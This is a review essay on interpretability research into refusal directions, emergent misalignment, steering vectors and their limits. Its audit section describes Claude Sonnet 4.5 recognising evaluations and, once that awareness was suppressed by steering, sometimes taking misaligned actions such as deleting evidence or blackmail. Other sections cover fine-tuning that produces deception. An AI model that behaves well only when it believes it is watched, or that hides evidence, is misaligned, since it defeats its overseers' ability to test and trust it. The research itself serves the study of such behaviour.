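Harm and morality overlap more in OLMo-3 than in GPT-OSS. In OLMo-3, the harm direction captures 0.46 of the moral directions, whereas in GPT-OSS only 0.18 of the harm direction lies within them. This overlap with moral content doesn't imply overlap with moral judgement, since OLMo-3's direction for deciding to refuse and its direction for judging an action right or wrong have a cosine similarity of only 0.10.

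Llama is the clearest exception. Copying its moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the full effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while copying harm alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Removing Llama's refusal direction also cut its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, whereas the same operation barely changed OLMo-3's accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that Llama computes whether to refuse in earlier layers, from broader information. The result depends on measuring at layer 12, and he acknowledges that he could have chosen differently.

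All four models have a refusal direction, so repeating only the original procedure would have produced four successful replications. However, the structure behind that direction seems to vary between models. The reason is unknown, because the models differ in developer, size, tokeniser and type of training all at once. Comparing models that differ in only one of these would help explain why.

The paper also contains a failed replication. Zhao and colleagues had found that adding the harmfulness direction changes a model's answer when someone asks whether a request is harmful. Reblitz-Richardson flipped 33% of answers this way in Qwen 2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, he flipped 23% at first, but none once he scaled the vector to the size of the random vectors used for comparison. The original experiments used other versions of Llama, so this doesn't refute them, but it weakens what had been the best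 evidence for separating harm from refusal.

### Questions with and without answer options

A refusal finding may also not hold in another prompt format for the same model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on a standard set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. The model often refused the questions when they appeared without answer options, but almost never refused when it saw the options and an instruction to reply with one letter.

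The team computed a refusal direction for Llama from a separate dataset and measured how closely the activations matched it. At layer 11, activations on questions that Llama usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the direction in the open format, but only about 0.035 in the multiple-choice format, close to the 0.03 or so for harmless prompts. This suggests that the refusal signal barely forms in the multiple-choice format, rather than forming and then being outweighed by the tendency to answer with a letter.

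Epifantsev and colleagues also switched off the ten attention heads that most promoted the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I", which begins nearly all of Llama's refusals, rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. The team concludes that choosing a letter competes with refusing.

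That may be true late in the computation, but it cannot explain the weak signal at layer 11, because those heads are in layers 24 to 31 and information only flows forwards through the layers. Something earlier must have kept the refusal signal low. It could be the instruction to give one letter. Adding that instruction lowered the probability of "I" from about 0.5 to 0.05, whereas only telling the model that the question was multiple-choice left substantial refusal. However, the instruction would make "I" less likely even if the model still represented the question as one to refuse.

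Qwen3 8B behaved similarly, but its internals gave little support for the same explanation. The similarity to the refusal direction was close to zero in both formats, though the comparison included only 67 refused questions. Switching off the corresponding heads also did not bring refusals back. The team calls the Qwen results suggestive.

### Refusal in other languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) claims that a refusal direction from one language works in others, which is one of the boldest claims about generality. The words "safety-aligned" limit the claim to languages in which the model already reliably refuses harmful requests.

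In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 14B and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, which have relatively little text for models to learn from. Refusal directions worked broadly across languages if they came from one in which the model refused reliably or partially, but those from languages in which it mostly failed to refuse didn't work in any language, including other such languages. She concludes that universality is a matter of degree.

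The failures may be due more to the procedure than to the model. If a model answers harmful requests in Bashkir as readily as harmless ones, the difference between the two averages captures little about refusal. Ivanova also found that the similarity between two languages' directions only partly predicted whether one would work in place of the other, so comparing directions can't reliably replace testing behaviour.

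In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) studied why models refuse harmful requests less often in such languages. They tested three models with seven or eight billion weights in 18 languages, using 385 harmful requests and a harmless counterpart for each. Except in the languages with the least training text, a probe could distinguish harmful from harmless requests well, even in languages where the models often complied with the harmful ones. The activations did not extend far enough along the English refusal direction to trigger a refusal. This resembles Zhao and colleagues' cases in which a model represented a request as harmful but still answered it.

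In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes did little better than chance in the late layers, so the models may not reliably represent the harm. Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language, so the successful probes show that information about harm is present, but not that it takes the same form in every language or that the model uses it. In the languages with the least text, the directions that encoded harm were almost perpendicular to the English ones.

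The same pattern appears outside refusal. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) reports that the more similarly a model represents two languages, the better a steering vector transfers between them.

### Where emergent misalignment appears

Emergent misalignment replicates in some models but not others, so a general explanation must also account for the models that do not become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, trained copies of each on secure code, and compared how they completed 240 sentences. GPT-4o became misaligned, as it had in the original work. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs, while three others did in one of the two.

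Larger models tended to become more misaligned (correlation 0.67), but most of this relationship comes from models with more than 200 billion weights, and the size used for GPT-4o is a third-party estimate. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models tested became misaligned by the same measure, and the correlation rose to 0.90. But many of the test sentences concern harm and safety, so bad medical advice is much closer to the test's subject matter than insecure code is.

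The amount of training matters too. On average, the models that became misaligned on code had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task before any broad misalignment appeared. A model that looks immune may therefore just not have been trained long enough.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. For each behaviour, they expressed the change as a share of the room for it to get worse:

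Δ = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a behaviour rises from 20% of answers to 60%, Δ is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the results were:

| Model | Size in billions of weights | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 14 | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 0.220 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.197 |
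| Gemma 4 | 31 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 0.001 |

The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions. Schreiber and Goldstein's effect is concentrated in models with more than 70 billion weights, and Domingues and colleagues tested none that large. Domingues and colleagues also found that, averaged over their models, insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. This fits the earlier finding that insecure code rarely causes misalignment in smaller open models.

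The differences between families may have mundane causes. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its high score may reflect damage to the model rather than malice. Because of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, the fine-tuning method adjusted the attention components of only 16 of its 64 layers, and the team suspects that this limited the effect of fine-tuning. The team also trained each model only once per dataset, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show that repeat runs can differ.

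Models with equal rates of misalignment can misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on the eight standard questions. In 68% of these pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. A persona explanation that fits one model's mixture of bad behaviours may therefore not fit that of another model with the same rate.

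*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a more direct problem for that explanation. Models trained on insecure code for an openly educational purpose are supposed to stay well-behaved, but in that paper's Qwen 2.5 14B, the educational version led to 4.5% to 8.0% misaligned answers, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for ordinary insecure code. In the first step of training, the ordinary insecure code did push the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers, as expected, but this difference did not appear in what the model wrote.

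### Convergence between fine-tunes of one model

Researchers can compare structure most directly in models that share a starting point, because each direction, layer or attention head in one model then has a counterpart in the others. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared such models to study emergent misalignment. They found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models and could suppress misalignment in one using a direction from another, according to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026).

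*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a later paper, reports consistent results from three versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. On an index of how closely their internal changes lined up, the three versions scored 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same size. Training on financial advice also made the model favour misaligned answers about medicine. Training on medical advice had a similar effect on answers about finance, but it was less than a quarter as large.

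Haseeb and Tahir went from directions to components. They trained a three-billion-weight Qwen model on the same three subjects and ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the original model towards misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three versions. With random lists, the expected number of shared heads would be

368 × (5/368)³ ≈ 0.001

They then gave the top five heads in each version the output they would have had in the original model:

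| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads restored | With random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads were also partly interchangeable between versions. Haseeb and Tahir copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one version into another, and the copied outputs reproduced 59% to 119% of the effect that the second version's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. This is decent evidence of a common mechanism, but the tests used only nine prompts, and the answers used to find the directions all came from the medical version.

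The convergence also has a fairly simple explanation. All three versions began with the same weights, used the same training settings and learned from data produced by the same research group. Fine-tuning changes a model only a little, so similar data would probably change each version in whatever way was already easiest. This supports the idea that training on bad advice strengthens something the model already has, but it doesn't show whether a Llama or Gemma model has the same thing. Vetter and colleagues provide better evidence on that question. They found persona-like latents in four open models, though these represented rather different characters.

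### How reliable steering vectors are

Much of the evidence for shared structure relies on steering, which is less dependable than averages suggest. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that vectors computed from each of seven types of prompt had the intended effect on average, but that the effect varied greatly between inputs and was often the opposite of what was intended. For example, a vector that raises a score by 3 on seven of ten prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other three has an average effect of +1.5, even though it has the wrong effect on 30% of the prompts.

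Vectors for the same behaviour also often pointed in different directions depending on the type of prompt, which makes it hard to call any one of them *the* direction for that behaviour. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the individual differences behind a vector were similar to one another. A difference-in-means vector is the average of these differences, so if they vary widely, it may describe few of them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found the same unevenness with 250 training examples and 500 test examples per dataset, and better prompts did not eliminate it.

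Refusal is probably an easy case by this standard, since harmful and harmless requests differ in a fairly consistent way. Success with refusal is therefore little evidence that vaguer behaviours have a direction at all. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a score for predicting which concepts researchers can steer. Across several models, the score's correlation with the effect of steering was between 0.86 and 0.91. Some of this correlation is trivial, because concepts with a score near zero hardly respond to steering, but the score is still useful for identifying those concepts beforehand.

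Results from a few models also don't reliably predict results in others. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. The methods' inventors had tested them on only a handful. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. The three methods differ from the difference-in-means vectors for refusal and personas, so the findings about refusal and personas may hold up better, but a test on a similar scale is needed to establish that.

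### Moving a vector between models

A vector from one model usually cannot go straight into another, because the two may have activations of different lengths, and nothing makes the fifth number in one correspond to the fifth in the other. Researchers therefore run the same texts through both models and fit a translation between their activations:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Here h_A and h_B are the two models' activations for the same text, M is a table of numbers and b is a constant vector. A steering vector is a difference between two averages, so b cancels and the translated vector is

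v_B = M v_A

If M simply rotates two-number activations by a quarter turn, for instance, the vector (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3). A vector used for reading rather than steering needs a different rule. A probe w from model A scores an activation by taking its dot product with w, so to use it in model B one first translates the activation back with a reverse map N:

w·(N h_B) = (Nᵀw)·h_B

The translated probe is therefore Nᵀw. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares how well vectors transfer as probes and as steering vectors. The researchers fit the maps without texts about the concept, so a translated vector can only work if the map happens to align the two models' encodings of it.

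Some steering vectors transfer between models of different sizes in the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) translated vectors between the two-billion-weight and nine-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2, and the translated vectors could still change the language of a model's replies. Whole sparse autoencoders needed further training to transfer. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3 with vectors from the one-billion and three-billion versions. In most cases, the steering effects followed trends similar to those of the larger model's own vectors.

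If this worked reliably, researchers could save compute by finding a vector in a small model and using it in a large one, which is the aim of *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025). But both successes involve models from the same family. Models in a family usually share much of their training data, and developers sometimes train the smaller ones on the larger ones' outputs, so vectors should transfer most easily within a family.

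*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) is a harder test because it includes models that process images. It fits a rotation on some concepts and tests it on others, then compares the translated vectors with random ones and with a rotation fitted to mismatched concepts. The mismatched rotation is an important control because a flexible map might produce some effect regardless of the concepts used to fit it. According to the paper's title, language and vision models agree "approximately up to a rotation". But models could share a representation of ordinary concepts without sharing a mechanism for refusing requests or adopting a persona.

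### Small open models and frontier systems

Most of the models in these studies have between 3 and 70 billion weights. Arditi and colleagues tested refusal in models of up to 72 billion, but the 2026 studies of refusal across families, formats and languages included no model above 20 billion. Developers don't publish the sizes of their strongest systems, but those systems are almost certainly much larger. Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and a model with 671 billion weights, but they measured only what the models wrote.

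The main evidence about the internals of commercial models comes from their developers. OpenAI found the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o, and Anthropic studied arithmetic in Claude 3.5 Haiku and emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stronger systems have since replaced all three models. Outside researchers don't have access to the weights, so they cannot repeat these experiments and can only try the same methods on smaller open models, as Vetter and colleagues did with personas.

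The answer could also depend on model size. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 in a model with 160 million weights to 9 of 23 in one with 6.9 billion, and the average effect of steering grew about 3.4 times. Both models belong to the Pythia family, so the comparison is cleaner than most. If the trend continued, directions would describe large models better than small ones. But "steerable" here means scoring above 0.1 on the paper's own predictive measure, and most concepts still fell short of that in the larger model.

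## Whether steering and ablation amount to understanding

Most of the causal evidence on refusal and personas comes from steering and ablation. These methods let researchers control a behaviour without necessarily understanding it. A safety audit of a commercial model shows how hard it can be to tell what researchers have learned from a successful intervention.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

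Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, its researchers put the model in 100 invented situations that gave it a chance to misbehave. In one, the model has been leaking a company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but the model could use a maintenance window to delete the evidence without leaving a record. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model took no misaligned action in any of the 100 situations, but in over 80% of them it remarked that it seemed to be in a test.

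A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may not behave well in real use. The researchers tried to suppress this recognition, which they call evaluation awareness, by subtracting vectors from the model's activations. Some of the vectors were sparse-autoencoder latents, such as one for fake or suspicious content. Others came from pairs of contrasting statements, such as that a scenario was fictional or that it was real. Subtracting any of these vectors made the model mention tests less often. Subtracting some of them also led to misaligned actions, mostly in 1% to 5% of the situations and at most in 8% or 9%.

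Google DeepMind describes this as revealing that the model was misaligned at a rate of roughly 8%. Anthropic's figures support a weaker claim. The 8% is the largest effect among several vectors, and most of the others had a smaller effect or none, so there is no reason to treat it as the model's true rate. The effect also depended on the test. On 50 prompts that invited the model to sabotage research, it mentioned being in a test every time, and subtracting the vectors raised misaligned actions from zero to a few percent. On a test about financial crime, misaligned actions stayed at zero.

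Google DeepMind also says that the model deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic is more cautious and points out that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, with no strategy involved.

Google DeepMind concludes from the case that partial understanding was enough. That is fair if the aim was to find out whether a score of zero could be trusted, since the experiment gave good reason to doubt it. But partial understanding was not enough to predict how often the model would misbehave in real use, or to explain why. The problem remains. Anthropic reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, although the effects on its behaviour have been modest so far.

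### Whether the vector itself carried misalignment

The subtracted vector might have made the model less ethical directly. Suppose the first number in an activation measures evaluation awareness and the second measures ethical restraint, and the researchers' vector is v = (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting it twice from the activation (3, 3) gives

(3, 3) − 2 × (0.5, 0.5) = (2, 2)

The model would now mention tests less often and behave worse, even if its restraint had never depended on recognising the test.

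Anthropic says it can't rule this out but considers it unlikely, because the contrasting statements did not mention good or bad behaviour and the latents did not seem to represent ethics. That argument relies on what the vectors look like, but the financial-crime test offers some evidence about their effects. The model mentioned being in a test in only 10% of those cases, so a vector that mainly affected awareness should have had little effect there, while one that removed restraint should still have caused misconduct. Steering caused none, though the model may just be very reluctant to commit financial crimes.

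Other results do not fit easily with the simple explanation that the model refrained from blackmail because it recognised the test. According to Google DeepMind's account of the project, several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to blackmail anyone. Anthropic suggests that some vectors affect only whether the model talks about tests and others affect whether it recognises them. This is plausible, but it makes the explanation harder to refute, because researchers can put any vector that fails to produce blackmail into the first group.

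### From control to understanding

The case for treating such results as understanding has three premises:

1. Changing the direction changes the behaviour as the researchers predicted.
2. The best explanation is that the direction carries the cause of the behaviour.
3. Knowing the cause of a behaviour is understanding it.

Critics of steering usually dispute the claim about causes, but the claim about prediction also needs more evidence than it seems to. A behaviour can change because the researchers altered what produces it, or because they disrupted many things in the model at once.

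Random vectors help to separate these possibilities. Anthropic subtracted ten randomly chosen latents, scaled to the same length as the latents for evaluation awareness. The random latents reduced mentions of tests by less than the evaluation-awareness latents did, and caused no misaligned actions. The comparison is less exact for the vectors from contrasting statements, because their lengths varied. Google DeepMind says the most effective method was a vector from a single contrasting pair, so the strongest result may lack a matched random control.

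It is harder to rule out damage to the model's other abilities. The researchers adjusted the steering strength by trial and error and left out transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled, but a model can write fluently while reasoning badly. In the situation with the leaked techniques, the steered model deleted the files without the written deliberation that usually accompanies this. Anthropic suggests that the model may have been taking every available action without considering the ethics, or that steering may have degraded its reasoning. Testing its general abilities at the same steering strength would help show whether steering had damaged them. Similar tests found little damage from removing the refusal direction.

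It is also unclear how far anyone predicted the result. Google DeepMind says the work began with curiosity about what would happen if the model were steered towards thinking it was in real use, and the blackmail turned up afterwards. A result discovered this way still needs a new test. Researchers should also predict where the effect will appear, because a vector that works on average can have the opposite effect on many individual prompts.

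### Different vectors with the same effect

Suppose the intervention passes all these checks. The direction may still not be the one the model uses. If a model's output depends only on the first number in an activation, adding (1, 1) and adding (1, −1) both raise it by exactly 1. Yet the two vectors are perpendicular:

(1, 1)·(1, −1) = 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

Two researchers could each find one of these vectors, see it work perfectly, and name it after whatever the second number tracks. The direction that matters is (1, 0), which neither researcher would have found.

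Ablation can help here, because ablating the two vectors changes the output by different amounts. Take the activation (2, 1), for which the output is 2. Removing the component along (1, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5) and an output of 0.5, while removing the component along (1, −1) leaves (1.5, 1.5) and an output of 1.5. Removing the component along (1, 0) brings the output to zero. Researchers who use both interventions can therefore rule out some directions that they could not rule out by steering alone.

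Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the general version of the argument. For a small change, the effect of a steering vector v on the model's output scores is approximately αJv, where the table J records how sensitive each score is to each number in the activation. If there is a vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

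and v + v₀ works exactly as well as v. Any multiple of v₀ would do, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors. In the example above, v₀ is (0, −2), which turns (1, 1) into (1, −1).

The algebra is sound, but J changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another. The experiments are less convincing. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. Automatic classifiers rated the answers about the same with and without the addition, but the added vectors changed the models' raw output scores in ways the classifiers did not detect. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9.

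They also estimated how much of the activation space has no influence on the output by looking for directions along which activations hardly varied over 200 prompts. But 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 independent directions, so most of the Llama model's 4,096-dimensional space would show no variation regardless of its influence. And a direction along which activations hardly vary may still have a large effect on the output if someone steers the model along it.

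So the experiments don't establish how common equivalent vectors are, but because such vectors are possible, we can't infer a vector's meaning from its effect. The 11 refusal directions are a practical example, since nearly all of them could make a model refuse almost everything.

### Dormant directions and backup components

An intervention can even succeed by opening a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units and simply returns its input x:

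h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only the third unit carries the input's effect to the output. The first varies with the input but has no influence on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

When the network's input is 3, h = (3, 0, 3). Replacing the component along (1, 1, 0) with the one from a run with the input 5 raises each of the first two units by 1. This gives (4, 1, 3), so the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, just as if the researchers had changed the input to 5. Yet the third unit, which normally carries the input, still holds 3. The direction combines the first unit, which distinguishes the two inputs, with the second, which can affect the output, and neither unit does both.

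Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the task of identifying an indirect object. They searched for the direction in one MLP layer that best made the model favour the wrong name. Copying activations along it reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas copying the whole layer slightly strengthened that preference. This difference would be very odd if the layer normally carried the information. When they removed the part of the direction that could not influence the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. After a similar check on a direction in the residual stream, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

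Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the examples in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues concede part of the point for their toy network, where rotating the hidden units would swap the roles of the real and illusory directions. They argue that this is harder in real models, because the rotation would have to mix separate components.

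The findings on refusal and personas are probably less exposed to this problem than the MLP result. Most of them concern the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions. A difference in means also leaves out dormant directions almost by definition, since a dormant direction has about the same value on both sets of prompts. But vectors that researchers optimise for their effect on behaviour, such as those in the search for refusal cones, could still include dormant directions.

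Ablation has a different weakness, called self-repair, in which later components compensate for what the researcher removed. Suppose a component normally adds 4 points to the score of an answer. When a researcher removes it, a backup that is usually inactive adds 3 points, so the score drops by only 1 and the component looks unimportant. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence of such backups in large language models, and Google DeepMind lists self-repair among the reasons causal interventions don't give clean information. Self-repair also makes the refusal results harder to interpret. Some refusals survived when researchers removed the safety direction, and they may have come from routes that were already active or from routes that became active only after the removal.

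### Controlling a behaviour from the wrong place

Claims about where a model stores something have a similar problem. Researchers have used activation patching to find the layers that seem to hold a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, and then edited the weights there to change the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit does not show that the location was necessary or the best place to edit. Makelov and colleagues summarise the results as showing that such edits can work even in weights where the fact is supposedly absent. They propose that the edit opens a dormant pathway in the layer. They also note that edited models often fail to update related facts, as one would expect if the edit had attached a new answer to a question without changing the model's information about the subject.

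In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried the same kind of check on truthfulness. An earlier method had used probes to select 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, and steering at those heads made the model's answers more truthful. Steering at 16 random heads was much less effective, which looked like good evidence that the selected heads were special.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the standard steering vector with the best edit they could train for each set of heads. Editing the selected heads worked about as well as training the output weights of every attention layer, and editing the random heads often worked just as well. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them matched the full training, though none of the five had stood out in the probes.

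The random heads had seemed inferior because the standard intervention happened to suit the selected heads better, so a comparison with random heads can mislead. The trained edit's success shows that one can often control a behaviour from places that have no special connection with it, so switching off the Bible-verse neurons could improve number comparisons even if the error began somewhere else. The edit's success doesn't show that truthfulness is everywhere in the model, because a trained edit can also bring in new behaviour from outside.

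### Several explanations that all fit

Researchers might hope to avoid these problems by explaining the whole computation instead of a single direction. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a complete explanation would at least be unique. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for (1, 0) and (0, 1).

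The network was small enough for the team to try every possible circuit, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each of these circuits could be consistently interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways. The team also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for each inside the network. Both passed every causal test, in a total of 159 different arrangements.

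The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. This effect may also reduce the number in language models, which use the same weights for many different tasks, but nobody can count the possible explanations in a network of that size.

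The causal tests in such work compare a network with an algorithm. Researchers change a step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the two still give the same answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends this approach to avoid "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that the approach can't rule out such stories if the translation between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complex, because any network then matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They got a perfect match on the indirect-object task with language models that had random weights and so could not do the task.

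Simple translations don't have this flaw, and a direction is about as simple as a translation can be. Sutter and colleagues also found that a perfect match required less complicated translations as training progressed, so the simplicity of a translation seems to reflect something real about the model. The flaw matters more when models encode information non-linearly, as in the study of an agent's map of its grid. A researcher who allows a more flexible translation in such cases may find more of what the model represents, but may also find things the model doesn't represent.

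### Causes and mechanisms

Even if a direction does cause a behaviour, philosophers of science disagree about how much finding it teaches us. On James Woodward's interventionist account, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not cause it, because pushing the needle down would not change the weather. Woodward holds that explaining an event means being able to say how it would have differed if its causes had been different.

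Steering fits this account well because researchers intervene on the model and can vary the strength of the intervention. But Woodward also requires that an intervention affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. If the vector in the Claude audit lowered ethical restraint as well as evaluation awareness, the experiment was not an intervention on evaluation awareness in his sense. His account therefore makes it easier to count control as explanation, but doubts remain about what the vector represents.

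Other philosophers, including Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, hold that explaining a phenomenon usually means describing its mechanism: the parts, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the result. Someone who flips a light switch can know that it turns on the light, and predict what the next flip will do, without knowing anything about the wiring. Similarly, most steering results identify something that changes the model's output, but provide little information about what controls it or which parts of the model use it.

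Barez and colleagues make a similar point about interpretability, that describing features in isolation leaves out how components interact. This interaction can be described without a diagram of attention heads and neurons. They mention research from the 1990s that grouped a network's internal states into a few kinds and described its decisions as moves from one kind to another. The work on addition in GPT-J comes closer to such a description than the work on refusal, because it describes a sequence of stages, though it leaves one unexplained.

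Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters if several explanations fit. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to allow prediction and control. Physicists, for example, accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. The comparison holds only where the predictions are identical. Two accounts of evaluation awareness that make the same predictions in 100 test situations may make different predictions about the model's behavior in real use, which is what a developer cares about.

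### What a surprising prediction is worth

Defenders of steering reasonably reply that if a hypothesis about a model's internals leads to a surprising prediction that turns out to be right, the researchers probably know something true, even if they don't know the whole mechanism. Google DeepMind gives the example of refusal. If a single direction mediates refusal, removing that direction should make a model answer harmful requests, and it does.

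How much this proves depends on how likely the result would have been anyway. Suppose a result has an 80% chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Seeing it multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis by eight. But suppose the researchers try 20 vectors and report success if any one of them works. If each has an independent 10% chance of working for some irrelevant reason, the chance of at least one success is

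1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

and a success hardly changes the odds at all. The separation of harmfulness from refusal was persuasive in the original experiments because the researchers predicted opposite answers from two directions that otherwise looked alike. In the Claude audit, the largest effect among many vectors deserves less weight.

One part of the audit does better in this respect. The latent for fake or suspicious content had already stood out because it became more active on the test situations during training. Subtracting it then increased several kinds of concerning behaviour in a separate set of longer, simulated conversations, by more than subtracting random latents did. In most of these cases, the model went along with harmful instructions and showed no sign of pursuing a harmful aim of its own.

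Partial knowledge of this kind is real knowledge, though it can fail without warning. Sailors drank lemon juice to prevent scurvy long before anyone had identified vitamin C, and it worked. When the Royal Navy later switched to limes, scurvy returned on polar expeditions, because limes contained much less of the vitamin and nobody knew that this was the property that mattered.

### Tests that would turn control into explanation

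Researchers can check whether a direction matters when they are not steering or ablating it. Anthropic did this with an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, sampling ten answers to each of the 100 test situations. Among the answers that did not mention a test, the activity of the evaluation-awareness latents weakly predicted which ones were misaligned. The latents' activity on the prompts alone was an even weaker predictor. The latents therefore seem to play some part in the model's ordinary behaviour but to explain little of the variation in it.

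Steering may also push activations to values they never reach in normal use, so researchers should report how far the altered activations lie from ordinary ones. They can remove the part of a vector that has no influence on later layers, as Makelov and colleagues did, and test whether the rest still works. If they claim to have found where in the model something happens, they should compare their intervention there with the best one they can find elsewhere.

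To tell whether a vector represents evaluation awareness or ethical restraint, researchers need cases in which a model has one without the other. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to behave differently under evaluation, which provides a known answer to check against. A particularly clean version would use a model trained to show a morally neutral habit, such as writing in short paragraphs, only during tests. Subtracting a vector for evaluation awareness should remove the habit without changing the model's ethics. If the model's conduct also got worse, the vector would represent something besides evaluation awareness.

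Researchers still need to work out what produces the direction and what responds to it. Anthropic says that it does not yet understand the mechanism behind its results and suggests that attribution and circuit-finding methods could help. Researchers could already test two competing explanations by stating the model's principles in the prompt while the vector is still suppressed. This should restore good behaviour if recognising a test merely reminds the model of its principles, but it should make much less difference if the model behaves well in order to pass the test.

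## Whether later research builds on the findings

Researchers still use the difference in means, sparse autoencoders and steering years after others introduced them. This shows that the tools are useful, but it is weak evidence that the findings have lasted, because a technique can stay popular after the claim that came with it turns out to be wrong. A better test is to suppose that an earlier claim about models is false and ask which later conclusions would fail. If refusal directions turned out to have little to do with refusal, an explanation of jailbreaks based on those directions would fail, but a study of sarcasm that only borrowed the averaging method from the refusal research would be unaffected.

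Three signs suggest that findings are accumulating as well as tools:

- Premise: later researchers need the finding to be true for their own conclusions to hold.
- Refinement: later work narrows or divides the finding, but most of the original evidence still counts.
- Convergence: researchers who start from a different problem arrive at the same structure inside the model.

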